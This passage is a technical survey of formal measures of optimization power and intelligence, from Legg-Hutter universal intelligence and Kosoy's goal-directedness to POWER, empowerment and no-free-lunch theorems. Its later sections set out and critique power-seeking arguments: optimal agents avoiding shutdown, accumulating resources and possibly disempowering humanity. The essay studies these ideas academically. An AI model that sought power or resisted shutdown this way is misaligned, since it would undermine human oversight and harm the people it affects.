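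That defence works for the realised score and the minimum, but not for an average over starting states, because the weights turn even a deterministic system into a lottery from the measurer's point of view. For the idiot, "half throne, half field" is a lottery over X6 and X0, and somebody has to decide how good it is. An expected potential score therefore requires either utilities or a decision to treat bits as utilities.

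### Weighting environments by simplicity

With two starting states, equal weights look natural. With infinitely many environments, no set of equal weights adds up to one. Shane Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter had proposed a solution the year before Yudkowsky published his formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the score of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

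Here $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

Suppose the throne takes two more bits to describe than the field, and reward is utility divided by 7. The field then gets four times as much weight as the throne. If these were the only two environments and their weights were scaled to add up to one, the brilliant person would score about 0.66 and the idiot about 0.17.

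The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle of favouring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An agent never knows for certain which environment it is in, so Legg and Hutter wanted a score that rewards agents, on average, for betting on simple explanations. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because a very complex environment can still be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

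Their example of "dumb luck" gives a reason for using potential scores that the lottery-ticket example doesn't. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?". A player who says yes wins the note. By the thirteenth round, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but in this game the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in that round. A player who isn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say no and survive.

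Averaging over chance can't correct this result, because the game involves no chance. The questioner shoots the sensible player in round thirteen every time the game is replayed from the start. In the lottery case, the measurer could average over draws while keeping the buyer's circumstances fixed, but here the circumstances themselves are unlucky, so the measurer has to vary them. The sensible player comes out ahead only when the measurer also counts other games, including the simpler one in which answering yes always wins the note.

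The formula ranks some simple agents in an intuitive order. An agent that acts at random scores low, but not zero, because some environments reward every agent. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it is superb in one fairly complex environment and useless in nearly all others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations scores higher. 90% of the time it picks the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random. A version whose table covers the last two steps instead of one scores higher still. This ordering makes sense for general ability, but someone worried about a system that excels at one dangerous task would learn little from that system's total score.

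The time horizon also affects any such score. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a steady reward of 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 steps, the first has 900 and the second has 936. Legg and Hutter avoid fixing a horizon by capping each environment's total reward at 1, which makes the timing of rewards part of the environment's definition.

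Universal intelligence also differs from optimization power in that the environment sets the goal. Yudkowsky's formula uses the process's own preference ordering, so a sonnet writer who insists on Andromeda can score badly just because the goal is ambitious. In Legg and Hutter's framework, every agent tries to collect reward, and each environment determines what earns it. The sum therefore covers different goals as well as different circumstances.

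Tyler's complaint about exhaustive search applies here too, since the formula puts no limit on how an agent works internally. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible future in every computable environment before each move, gets the highest score, but nobody could build it. Nobody can calculate an ordinary agent's exact score either, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition and leave practical tests, which would have to use a finite sample of environments, to later work.

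### Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, instead started by asking if an observer can tell, from a system's behaviour alone, whether it is pursuing a goal and how intelligently. She describes behaviour as a policy, a rule that determines the system's next action from everything it has seen and done so far.

Her first idea was to call a policy goal-directed if it is the best possible one for some goal and some set of beliefs about the world. Every policy passes that test. An observer can always invent a goal that rewards exactly what the system does, or a belief that doing anything else leads to disaster. Kosoy therefore charges for the complexity of the goal and the beliefs. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there is some utility function $U$ and some prior $\zeta$ (a probability distribution over environments) such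 that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ satisfies

$$C(\pi') \ge C(U) + D_{KL}(\zeta_0 \| \zeta) + g$$

$C$ measures complexity, and the middle term on the right measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior $\zeta_0$ that favours simple environments. Any rule that matches the policy's results must be at least $g$ bits more complex than the goal and beliefs combined. A policy scores highly when its goal and beliefs can be described much more briefly than any rule that achieves the same results.

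Kosoy noted that if the goal and beliefs are fixed, $g$ is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power. The formula in *Measuring Optimization Power* lets the measurer weight outcomes instead of counting them. If the measurer treats each policy as an outcome and gives it a baseline weight of $2^{-C}$, the total weight of all policies at least as good as $\pi$ comes mostly from the simplest of them. The base-two logarithm of one over that total is therefore roughly the simplest policy's complexity. With $U$ and $\zeta$ fixed, $g$ differs from that complexity only by a constant.

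This baseline fixes the problem in Toby's example of the 10-million-bit string. Printing all zeros now scores almost nothing, because a tiny program can do it. For the same reason, a printer with room for twenty digits no longer doubles the score of an agent that prints 0.

Penalizing a program's length doesn't deal with exhaustive search, which is short to write and slow to run. One version of Kosoy's measure also penalizes time and memory. It uses the logarithm of the running time, so a brute-force search through $n$ bits incurs about the same penalty as writing the $n$-bit answer into the program. Exhaustive search then gets a high score only on problems where no method with a smaller penalty does as well, which answers much of Tyler's objection.

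A critic pointed out that for any policy, one can write a goal that rewards only that policy, with hardly any added complexity. Kosoy agreed, but observed that such a goal is about as complex as the policy itself, so $g$ is roughly zero and the policy earns no credit. She has recommended a similar correction for comparing one algorithm across many goals, because a program with a complicated goal written into it would otherwise look more powerful just because it is longer.

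Legg and Hutter's measure and Kosoy's both depend on the programming language used to define complexity. Kosoy argues, however, that changing the language can transform Legg and Hutter's ranking but shifts her measure only by a constant. Her measure is a potential score in the sense that $\zeta$ covers many environments, but the observer looks for the goal and beliefs under which the policy does best. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) later addressed the same question of how far a system can be seen as optimizing a goal, using causal models in which the goal can involve any variable.

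### What someone else would have done

Another way to remove the advantage of position is to measure how much better or worse the process does than a standard reference agent in the same situation. The reference could be a null agent that leaves the environment to run its default course. Running the reference agent from the chosen mix of starting states and recording how often each outcome occurs can also supply the baseline distribution for Yudkowsky's formula.

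Suppose the reference in the kingdom is an ordinary villager, who would reach X5 from the throne (1.42 bits) and X1 from the field (0.19 bits). The idiot king beats the villager by 0.58 bits, and the brilliant peasant beats the villager by 0.81. The peasant now ranks first without anyone changing places, because the villager would also have got most of the king's 2 bits from the throne.

This result depends on which villager is the reference. A villager who is hopeless at court but a competent farmer might reach X1 from the throne and X3 from the field. The king then leads by 1.81 bits to 0.32. The comparison also requires knowing how the villager would do on a throne he has never occupied, so it still relies on a hypothetical, but about the reference instead of the process being scored.

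If the brilliant person and the idiot are both scored from both places, using a reference agent doesn't change their ranking. Subtracting the first villager's average of 0.80 bits leaves them with 1.20 and 0.20 bits, still 1 bit apart. A reference agent is useful mainly when the processes being compared are in different positions and the measurer can't swap them.

Altair uses an average over starting states in a different way. His *draft the optimization toolbox*, an unfinished set of notes, is about whole systems and makes no split between agent and environment. Let $x$ be the system's initial state, $f^t(x)$ its state after time $t$, and $\Omega$ the number of bits that a state scores on the ordering. The system's gain over that period is

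$$\Omega(f^t(x) \mid x) = \Omega(f^t(x)) - \Omega(x)$$

Altair then takes the average gain over a set $X$ of initial states and subtracts it:

$$\Omega_{cf}(x,t) = \Omega(f^t(x) \mid x) - \Omega_{avg}(X,t)$$

He calls the result counterfactual optimization. It corrects for systems that climb the ordering by default. If lower positions rank higher, a ball on a slope gains bits from almost any starting point by rolling down, and subtracting the average gain removes the credit for this.

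This formula subtracts the average over starting states instead of using it as the score, which reverses the average's effect. Assume the kingdom begins in the same condition in every case, so that only the final bits matter. The idiot averages 1 bit over the two places and gets 2 from the throne, for a counterfactual score of +1. The brilliant person averages 2 bits and would get 3 from the throne, which is also +1. When $X$ contains only one person's two starting states, the formula measures how much the throne helps that person and cancels out the difference in ability.

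If $X$ contains all four combinations of person and place, the average is 1.5 bits. The idiot king again scores higher, at +0.5 against the brilliant peasant's −0.5. Altair's formula is a realised score with a better baseline, and it ranks the two men as Armstrong would.

Reliability can even lower the score under Altair's formula. A ruler who reaches X7 from every starting state has a potential score of 3 bits however the measurer weights the states. If $X$ contains only those states, the ruler's counterfactual optimization is 0, because success is the usual outcome. It is above 0 only if $X$ also includes states in which someone else is in charge or nobody is. Yudkowsky treated steering to the same region from many starting points as the mark of an optimization process, so the choice of $X$ determines whether the formula gives such a process a score above 0.

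Altair expected the formula to clarify the case of the bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but hardly seems to be optimizing anything. One reader excluded the cap because it stops doing its job as soon as something in its surroundings changes. This is a test of potential rather than realised achievement. Altair treats it separately, as robustness, and proposes perturbing a system's starting state to see how much of its optimization survives.

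### Random outputs from a fixed start

The proposal to replace an agent's output with noise, made in the comments on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, keeps the starting state fixed and varies what the agent does. With AlexMennen's correction, the score is

$$\frac{EU(\text{actual output}) - \text{mean } EU}{\text{standard deviation of } EU}$$

$EU$ is the expected utility the agent assigns to an output. The mean and standard deviation cover every output the agent could have produced, all weighted equally. For an AI that affects the world only through a one-gigabit network connection, these outputs are the 2 to the power of a billion signals it could send each second.

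In the kingdom, suppose someone on the throne can give eight orders, leading to X0 through X7, and someone in the field can take five actions, leading to X0 through X4. The king's X6 is 2.5 units above his average option, or 1.09 standard deviations. The peasant's X4 is 2 units above his average, or 1.41 standard deviations. The peasant scores higher, and the measurer doesn't need to put him on the throne or use a reference villager.

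The paralysed man and the prisoner benefit in the same way, but the prisoner's surroundings still limit his score. If his cell leaves him two options that differ in value, choosing the better one scores exactly 1, however clever he is. Choosing the best of eight options evenly spaced in value scores 1.53. If all his options are equally good, the standard deviation is zero and he has no score.

If one of about 209 billion possible strings opens a bank account and all the others do nothing, the village idiot who has been given the password scores some 457,000 standard deviations above the mean. Comparing his output with random ones removes the advantage of strong limbs or a high office, but not the advantage of being told the password.

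Altair replied that he had considered random output as a baseline and had three objections. The first was that someone has to list the possible outputs, and many optimization processes, such as forest fires, natural selection and car factories, have no clear boundary or output channel. The proposer answered that defining a process requires defining what it produces. For natural selection, one could compare the set of mutations that became established in a population with random subsets of all the mutations that arose in it. The proposer was less sure about forest fires, and wondered whether a concept that covered them might be too broad. Altair thought they clearly counted as optimization processes, since they reliably turn forests into burnt forests.

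He also objected to the equal weights. Giving each of $n$ outputs a probability of $1/n$ makes sense if the number of outputs is all we know, but we usually know more, such as that the process is an AI. The proposer didn't think the weights should represent probabilities. The aim is to judge the agent's choice against the alternatives, but the agent takes one option with certainty, so realistic probabilities would leave nothing to compare it with.

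Even on that view, the score depends on how the measurer lists the alternatives. If the peasant's list includes three more ways to ruin the harvest, each leading to X0, his score rises from 1.41 to 1.86 although he does the same thing. Equal weights are harmless only when the list has some justification, as it does for signals on a wire.

Altair's last objection was that random outputs can be extremely destructive, so they represent the status quo poorly. A car with no capability sits still, while a car that receives random commands lurches around and hits things. The proposer replied that driving a car with zero intelligence means blindly fiddling with its controls. The proposer thought that most random outputs do nothing unless they happen to control something people have built to have large effects, such as a bulldozer.

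In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare possible reference points for judging the damage an AI might do. They argue that an agent acting at random in the building game Minecraft would almost certainly change very little, so the result would be only slightly worse than if nobody had deployed an agent. In other environments, random actions could wreck everything. Because the value of random action varies so much, they reject it as a substitute for the value of deploying no agent. Game-playing research often sets 0 at the score of a random agent and 1 at the score of a human, so the meaning of 0 also varies from game to game.

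Minecraft also shows an advantage of using random outputs as the baseline instead of random states. In a world of a billion cells, each with 440 possible contents, specifying one arrangement takes about 8.8 billion bits. Suppose people have already built a fine city, and an AI that wants a fine city does nothing. If the baseline treats every arrangement as equally likely, the AI gets credit for an enormous number of bits that came from other people's work. With random outputs as the baseline, the city would still be standing, so the AI's unnormalised gain is close to zero.

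Comparing a system with no agent, as in Altair's stationary car, is therefore natural when deciding whether to use it, while comparing it with random action, as in the proposer's lurching car, is better for judging how well it chose among its options.

### Repeated runs as evidence of potential

All these scores depend on what would happen in unobserved cases. We can learn about the scores by running the process repeatedly and collecting realised scores. The machine that left an eight-state puzzle in its best state once and its second-best state twice scored 3, 2 and 2 bits. What we can infer from those runs about its long-run performance depends on how often it tends to reach the best state, and no single run shows that stable tendency.

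The reader who proposed the example suggested estimating that rate with Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. One success in three runs becomes two in five, or 40%. The machine scores 3 bits when it reaches the best state and 2 bits when it doesn't, so its expected score is about 2.4 bits. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is a 90% chance that the true expected score is between about 2.1 and 2.75 bits. After a hundred runs with forty successes, that range would narrow to roughly 2.3 to 2.5 bits.

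A machine with the 99.99% success rate that worried the reader would have about a one in 33 million chance of succeeding only once in three runs. Three runs are a small sample, but they are enough to make that particular worry remote.

A commenter in the June 2012 thread suggested another way to estimate ability from results. The method treats the process as if it drew $N$ options at random and kept the best, then finds the $N$ that makes the observed results most likely. For a single X6 on the eight-outcome scale, that is $N = 5$. A single X7 sets no upper limit on $N$, because a larger $N$ always makes it more likely, so one perfect result can't distinguish a good process from a vastly better one. The three puzzle runs together give a finite estimate of about 7 because not all of them ended in a perfect result.

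This kind of inference works only if the propensity stays the same from run to run. The machine mustn't wear out or learn, and the puzzles must come from the same mix of scrambled positions, which determines how much weight each starting state gets. If the owner supplies only lightly scrambled puzzles, the average estimates the machine's potential on those. More runs will make that estimate more precise but won't extend it to harder puzzles.

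Such runs are usually impossible for people. The same reader, for example, imagined restarting the universe from his birth many times with small changes, and finding that he averaged only a million bits and that the trillion he had achieved in this life were a fluke. Even thirty years of observing the idiot king achieve 2 bits a year would show very precisely what he does as king, but not that he would score 0 in the field.

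## Formulas that score a position instead of a process

A potential score keeps the process fixed and varies its starting state. A formula can instead score a position by fixing the starting state, assuming that an ideal agent occupies it, and averaging over the goals that agent might have. The score does not depend on which agent actually occupies the position. The two best-known measures of position are POWER, which is defined in exactly this way, and the older empowerment, which leaves goals out.

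### POWER and the room with three exits

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, which are models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. Their measure, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is

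$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$s$ is the agent's current state. $R$ is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state and represents one possible goal. $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma$, so a patient agent has a $\gamma$ close to 1. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that the best possible agent would collect from $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward just for being in $s$. The fraction in front turns the remaining total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

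Suppose an agent has to leave a room, and each exit leads to a different place where it will stay for good. The rewards of these places are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An ideal agent takes the exit with the highest reward, $r$, and collects $R(s) + r\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Subtracting $R(s)$ and multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ leaves $r$. With $n$ exits, $r$ is the highest of $n$ random draws, so it averages $n/(n+1)$, which is 1/2 for one exit and 3/4 for three.

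Yudkowsky's formula gives the same comparison in bits if the baseline is one random draw. The ideal agent averages about 1.4 bits in the room with one exit and 2.6 bits in the room with three, so the better position, with its two extra exits, is worth about 1.2 bits. A potential score for the process is meant to average out that difference.

The agent with one exit has no choice, so its POWER of 1/2 comes entirely from chance. A state in which the agent is permanently shut down also scores 1/2, so only differences in POWER measure control.

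They also depend on $\mathcal{D}$. If the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, then the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. The measurer chooses how much weight to give each goal, just as a potential score requires a weight for each starting state.

Turner and colleagues reduce this dependence by asking what holds for most ways of reassigning the same rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right he can get either an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them, and an outcome in which he survives is best in the other four.

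The general theorem compares two states where the futures available from one include, after relabelling, a copy of those available from the other. For any distribution of rewards, the permutations that give more POWER to the state with more options are at least as numerous as those that give more to the other. Under further conditions, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be optimal.

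But the best action doesn't always lead to more POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can go to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which it can reach three final states, or to a state with a POWER of 2/3, from which it can reach two of the same three by a shorter route. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the state with less POWER is the better choice two-thirds of the time, because going through the other state is a detour unless the third final state has the highest reward.

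### Replacing the ideal agent with a real one

Scoring positions as if the agent were ideal gives some strange results. An ideal agent can win the lottery because some ticket would win, but it would be odd to say that an ordinary buyer has that power. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the best plan the actual agent knows for each goal.

In their example, half the available actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand one. From the left, the agent can easily reach either of two final states. The right has three final states, but two of them can each be reached only by one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those actions. With uniform rewards, the scores are as follows.

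| Agent | POWER on the left | POWER on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every action | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Has not found the two rare actions | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The right-hand position is better for the ideal agent and worse for the ordinary one, so neither position is more powerful for every agent. Similarly, a throne is of little use to someone who doesn't know how a court works.

This version of POWER measures a process and a position together, because the score also changes with the agent's knowledge when its position stays the same. At the start, before going left or right, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. Once it has learned to reach the three easy final states, it scores 3/4, and if it learned to reach all five, it would score 5/6.

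### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), were looking for a general-purpose measure of how good a situation is for an animal or robot. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all give their owner more options. Empowerment measures those options as the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations:

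$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

$A$ is a sequence of actions, and $S$ is the agent's sensor reading afterwards. Their mutual information, $I(A;S)$, is the average number of bits the reading gives about which actions the agent took. It depends on $p(a)$, the probability of each action sequence, and empowerment is its largest value over all choices of $p(a)$.

If actions have deterministic effects, empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. The room with one exit scores 0 bits and the room with three scores about 1.58, provided the agent can tell apart the places the exits lead to. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) emphasises that the measure concerns the actions an agent could take, not the ones it actually takes. Two agents with the same body in the same room therefore have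 the same empowerment, even if one is much more intelligent than the other.

Empowerment also depends on the agent's body. Klyubin and colleagues write that an agent can increase its empowerment by moving to a better part of the world or by improving its sensors and actuators. Eyes add nothing in complete darkness, unless the agent can produce a flash that it sees. Empowerment therefore scores the body and its position together, so someone who counts the body as part of the process can't treat empowerment as a pure measure of position.

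Because the formula contains no goals, it can give a high score to useless control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with a person who has four possible goals, three time steps and a robot that controls what the person can do. The robot can block the goals and give the person seven switches unrelated to them. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight options and $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits over three steps. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the switches and unblock the goals. The person can then achieve one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or do nothing, which makes 13 possible histories and about 3.7 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher with the switches, even though the person can't achieve any of the goals.

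Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with the sum of the person's chances of attaining each goal. They also generated 50,000 random states in which every outcome was a possible goal, so that no control was useless. Even there, the average rank correlation between empowerment and goal attainment was only 0.58, where 1 would mean that both measures always ranked the states in the same order.

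### How a process changes its own starting state

Measures of position help to explain a realised score because they show how much an ideal agent would have gained from the same position. But adjusting the score for position may remove part of the process's own contribution, because a capable process can use its ability to reach a better position.

A hallway has two doors, one leading to a room with one exit and the other to a room with three. Each exit leads to a different final place, and each of the four places is equally likely to be the best. An ideal agent goes to the room with three exits 75% of the time, and an agent that picks doors at random goes there 50% of the time. Someone who starts measuring after the agents have left the hallway will therefore find the ideal agent in the room with three exits more often. Correcting for which room each agent is in would remove some of the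 credit for choosing well.

The same mistake is possible with someone like Stalin, whose office was partly his own achievement. A potential score can include the ability to improve one's position if the measurer starts the process in a modest position and lets it run long enough to gain a better one and use it. A short test would miss most of the benefit of that ability. The length of the run matters especially for an AI system that can obtain money or computer access for itself.

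### Thorstad's objections

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They caution that their theorems don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, since real-world agents rarely see everything relevant and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the results to many agents that aren't optimal, requiring only that a decision procedure be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one.

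Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these results fall well short of showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The theorems mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and he thinks it takes a separate argument to get from there to catastrophe.

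He also objects to counting permutations. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) develops the point with an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every alternative at 2 or less. The agent will choose to shut down, whatever it would have done with its values rearranged. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them, and the theorems don't establish that it could.

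He also objects that the threat may be easy to remove. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most permutations favour entering it. Either designers can neutralise agents by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are all much the same and treat Dreamland like an ordinary shutdown. In the second case, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

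Most of these objections concern what agents will do, so they don't undermine POWER as a measure of position. Dreamland, however, is also a problem for the measure. With independent uniform rewards, a patient agent that can choose among 99 dreams has a POWER of 0.99, while the ordinary shutdown state has 0.5. A modeller can therefore raise a position's score by splitting one state into many nearly identical ones, unless the reward distribution gives similar states similar rewards.

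### The 2025 reply

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who both questioned whether most goals give an agent reason to seek power. Tarsney drops the assumption that agents collect rewards step by step. On his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery over final outcomes that the other offers, plus others. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands the available lotteries in every direction, virtually every agent that maximises expected utility will choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

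The exits example shows how large such a risk could be. Suppose an agent must choose a room before it learns the rewards. It can have the room with one exit for certain, or try for the room with three and risk an outcome worth 0. The rooms are worth 1/2 and 3/4 on average, so trying for the room with three exits has the higher expected value as long as the chance of failure is below one in three.

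Tarsney's positive results apply only when one position clearly offers more than another, but most real choices involve trade-offs. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. In a four-outcome version of his example, position A lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and gives each of the others a chance of 1/6.

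| Agent's goals | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers A, and one that is hard to please prefers B. If the four utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, both positions average 0.6. POWER can rank any two positions because the measurer has chosen a distribution of goals, but that ranking may not match a particular agent's preference.

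Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that agents seek power by default, but it may have limited use for prediction. The idea is more useful if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, because that would help with almost any goal. It is less useful in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones, so Thorstad's question about what training produces remains open.

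Tarsney's account also allows one agent to have power without leaving another with less. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza.

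## What theorems say about separating a process from its environment

A courtier might score 3 bits from the throne and 0 from the field, while a farmer might score 1 from the throne and 2 from the field. If the throne has weight $w$ and the field $1-w$, the courtier's potential score is $3w$ and the farmer's is $w + 2(1-w) = 2-w$.

| Weight on the throne | Courtier (bits) | Farmer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
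| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The ranking flips at $w = 1/2$, although neither person has changed. The potential score still depends on the environment through the weights on starting states, even though it was meant to leave the environment out. The ranking can flip like this whenever each of two processes does better from some starting state, because a measurer can put nearly all the weight on a state that favours either one. The ranking is independent of the weights only if one process does better from every starting state, as the brilliant peasant did.

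Encapsulation still holds in a limited form, because once the measurer has fixed the weights, sending the courtier to a farm doesn't change his score. But the measurer still has to base the weights on something, and considerations such as how common thrones are or how much the measurer cares about them aren't facts about the courtier.

Some recent definitions make this dependence explicit. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) measures a system's "adaptive reach" as its average probability of success over a reference distribution of environments, and notes that other behavioural definitions also rely on task distributions, rewards or priors. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that a claim of general intelligence is undefined until someone specifies the tasks, their distribution, a performance measure and a resource budget.

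Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can make a system lose its status as "general". The label is fragile because it has a sharp threshold, but a potential score changes only slightly. If the label requires an average of 1.5 bits, the courtier qualifies at $w = 0.5$ but not at $w = 0.499$, where his score is 1.497 bits. When every score lies between 0 and 3 bits, moving 1% of the weight can change an average by at most 0.03 bits.

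### Worst cases, best cases and dominance

A measurer can avoid choosing weights by scoring each process on its worst result across starting states. But as in the dungeon example, one hopeless starting state gives every process the same minimum. Letting an opponent choose the weights doesn't help, because the opponent would put all the weight on the worst starting state.

A list of environments meant to cover everything has to include hopeless cases, which a short, carefully chosen list can leave out. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that the computable environments include a "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and a "heaven", where it is 1 forever. Every agent's lowest score across these environments is therefore 0, and its highest is 1.

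Removing heaven from the list wouldn't make the maximum a useful measure. For any fixed output, such as an endless string of sevens, some environment gives full reward for exactly that output. A program that can only print sevens therefore has the same best case as the most capable agent anyone could build.

The peasant ranked above the king without any weighting of the two places because he did better from both. Economists call this Pareto dominance, where one option is at least as good as another in every respect and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments.

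Leike and Hutter's proof starts by assuming that a clever policy dominates a foolish one. The two policies must then act differently after some history. We can construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the foolish policy's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The foolish policy gets more reward there, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments", and every policy has them. Any overall ranking of policies therefore depends on excluding some environments or giving them little weight.

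Another fix is to divide each result by the best result any agent could get from the same starting state. Starting in the dungeon then doesn't lower an agent's score, because even the best agent fails there. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows where this stops working. It considers agents that move between a finite number of states and pursue goals made of subgoals in sequence. Suppose such an agent is less than optimal and always takes the same action for a given state and goal. Then for any fraction of the best possible success rate, however small, there is a long enough goal on which the agent falls below that fraction.

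The reason is roughly that errors compound over long goals. An agent that completes each step 90% as reliably as the best agent will complete a chain of 50 steps only about 0.5% as reliably. If goals can be any length, the worst-case score relative to the best agent is close to zero for nearly perfect agents and poor ones alike. Limiting the length makes the worst case useful again, but the measurer then has to choose the limit.

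### No free lunch

Equal weights seem like the neutral choice when nobody knows which problems a process will face. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that they make all search algorithms tie. In their framework, a problem is a function $f$ that gives a value to each point in a finite space, and an algorithm uses the values it has seen to decide where to look next. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

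$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here $d_m$ is the sequence of values an algorithm finds by looking at $m$ different points, and the sum covers every possible function. Any performance measure based on those values therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

The smallest interesting case has two points, each with a value of 0 or 1, so there are four possible functions. The algorithm can evaluate only one point.

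| Function | Value at first point | Value at second point |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| Average of all four | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average without B | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Over all four functions, the average value is 1/2 at either point. Without function B, which is 1 only at the first point, an algorithm that looks at the second point finds twice the average value of one that looks at the first.

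The no-free-lunch theorem implies that, averaged over all functions, an algorithm that climbs hills is no better at finding peaks than one that descends them, and neither beats random search. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, if $n$ of $N$ points are optimal, any search that never revisits a point evaluates an average of $(N+1)/(n+1)$ points to find one of them. With 999 points and a single optimum, any such search evaluates 500 points on average.

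Igel and Toussaint also explain why dropping B breaks the tie. With equal weights, all algorithms tie exactly when the set of functions is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging the values of any function in the set gives a function in the set. Swapping the two values of C gives B, so a set that contains C without B isn't closed. With unequal weights, all algorithms tie exactly when functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability. In the example, the second point's advantage is the probability of C minus the probability of B. Which of the two algorithms does better depends on that difference, just as the comparison between the courtier and the farmer depended on $w$.

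Very few sets of functions meet the conditions for a tie. For functions that assign 0 or 1 to four points, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives 31 closed sets out of 65,535, and for eight points it gives 511 out of about $10^{77}$. Ordinary constraints also rule ties out. For example, a set of functions isn't closed if neighbouring points can't differ as sharply as the range of values would allow.

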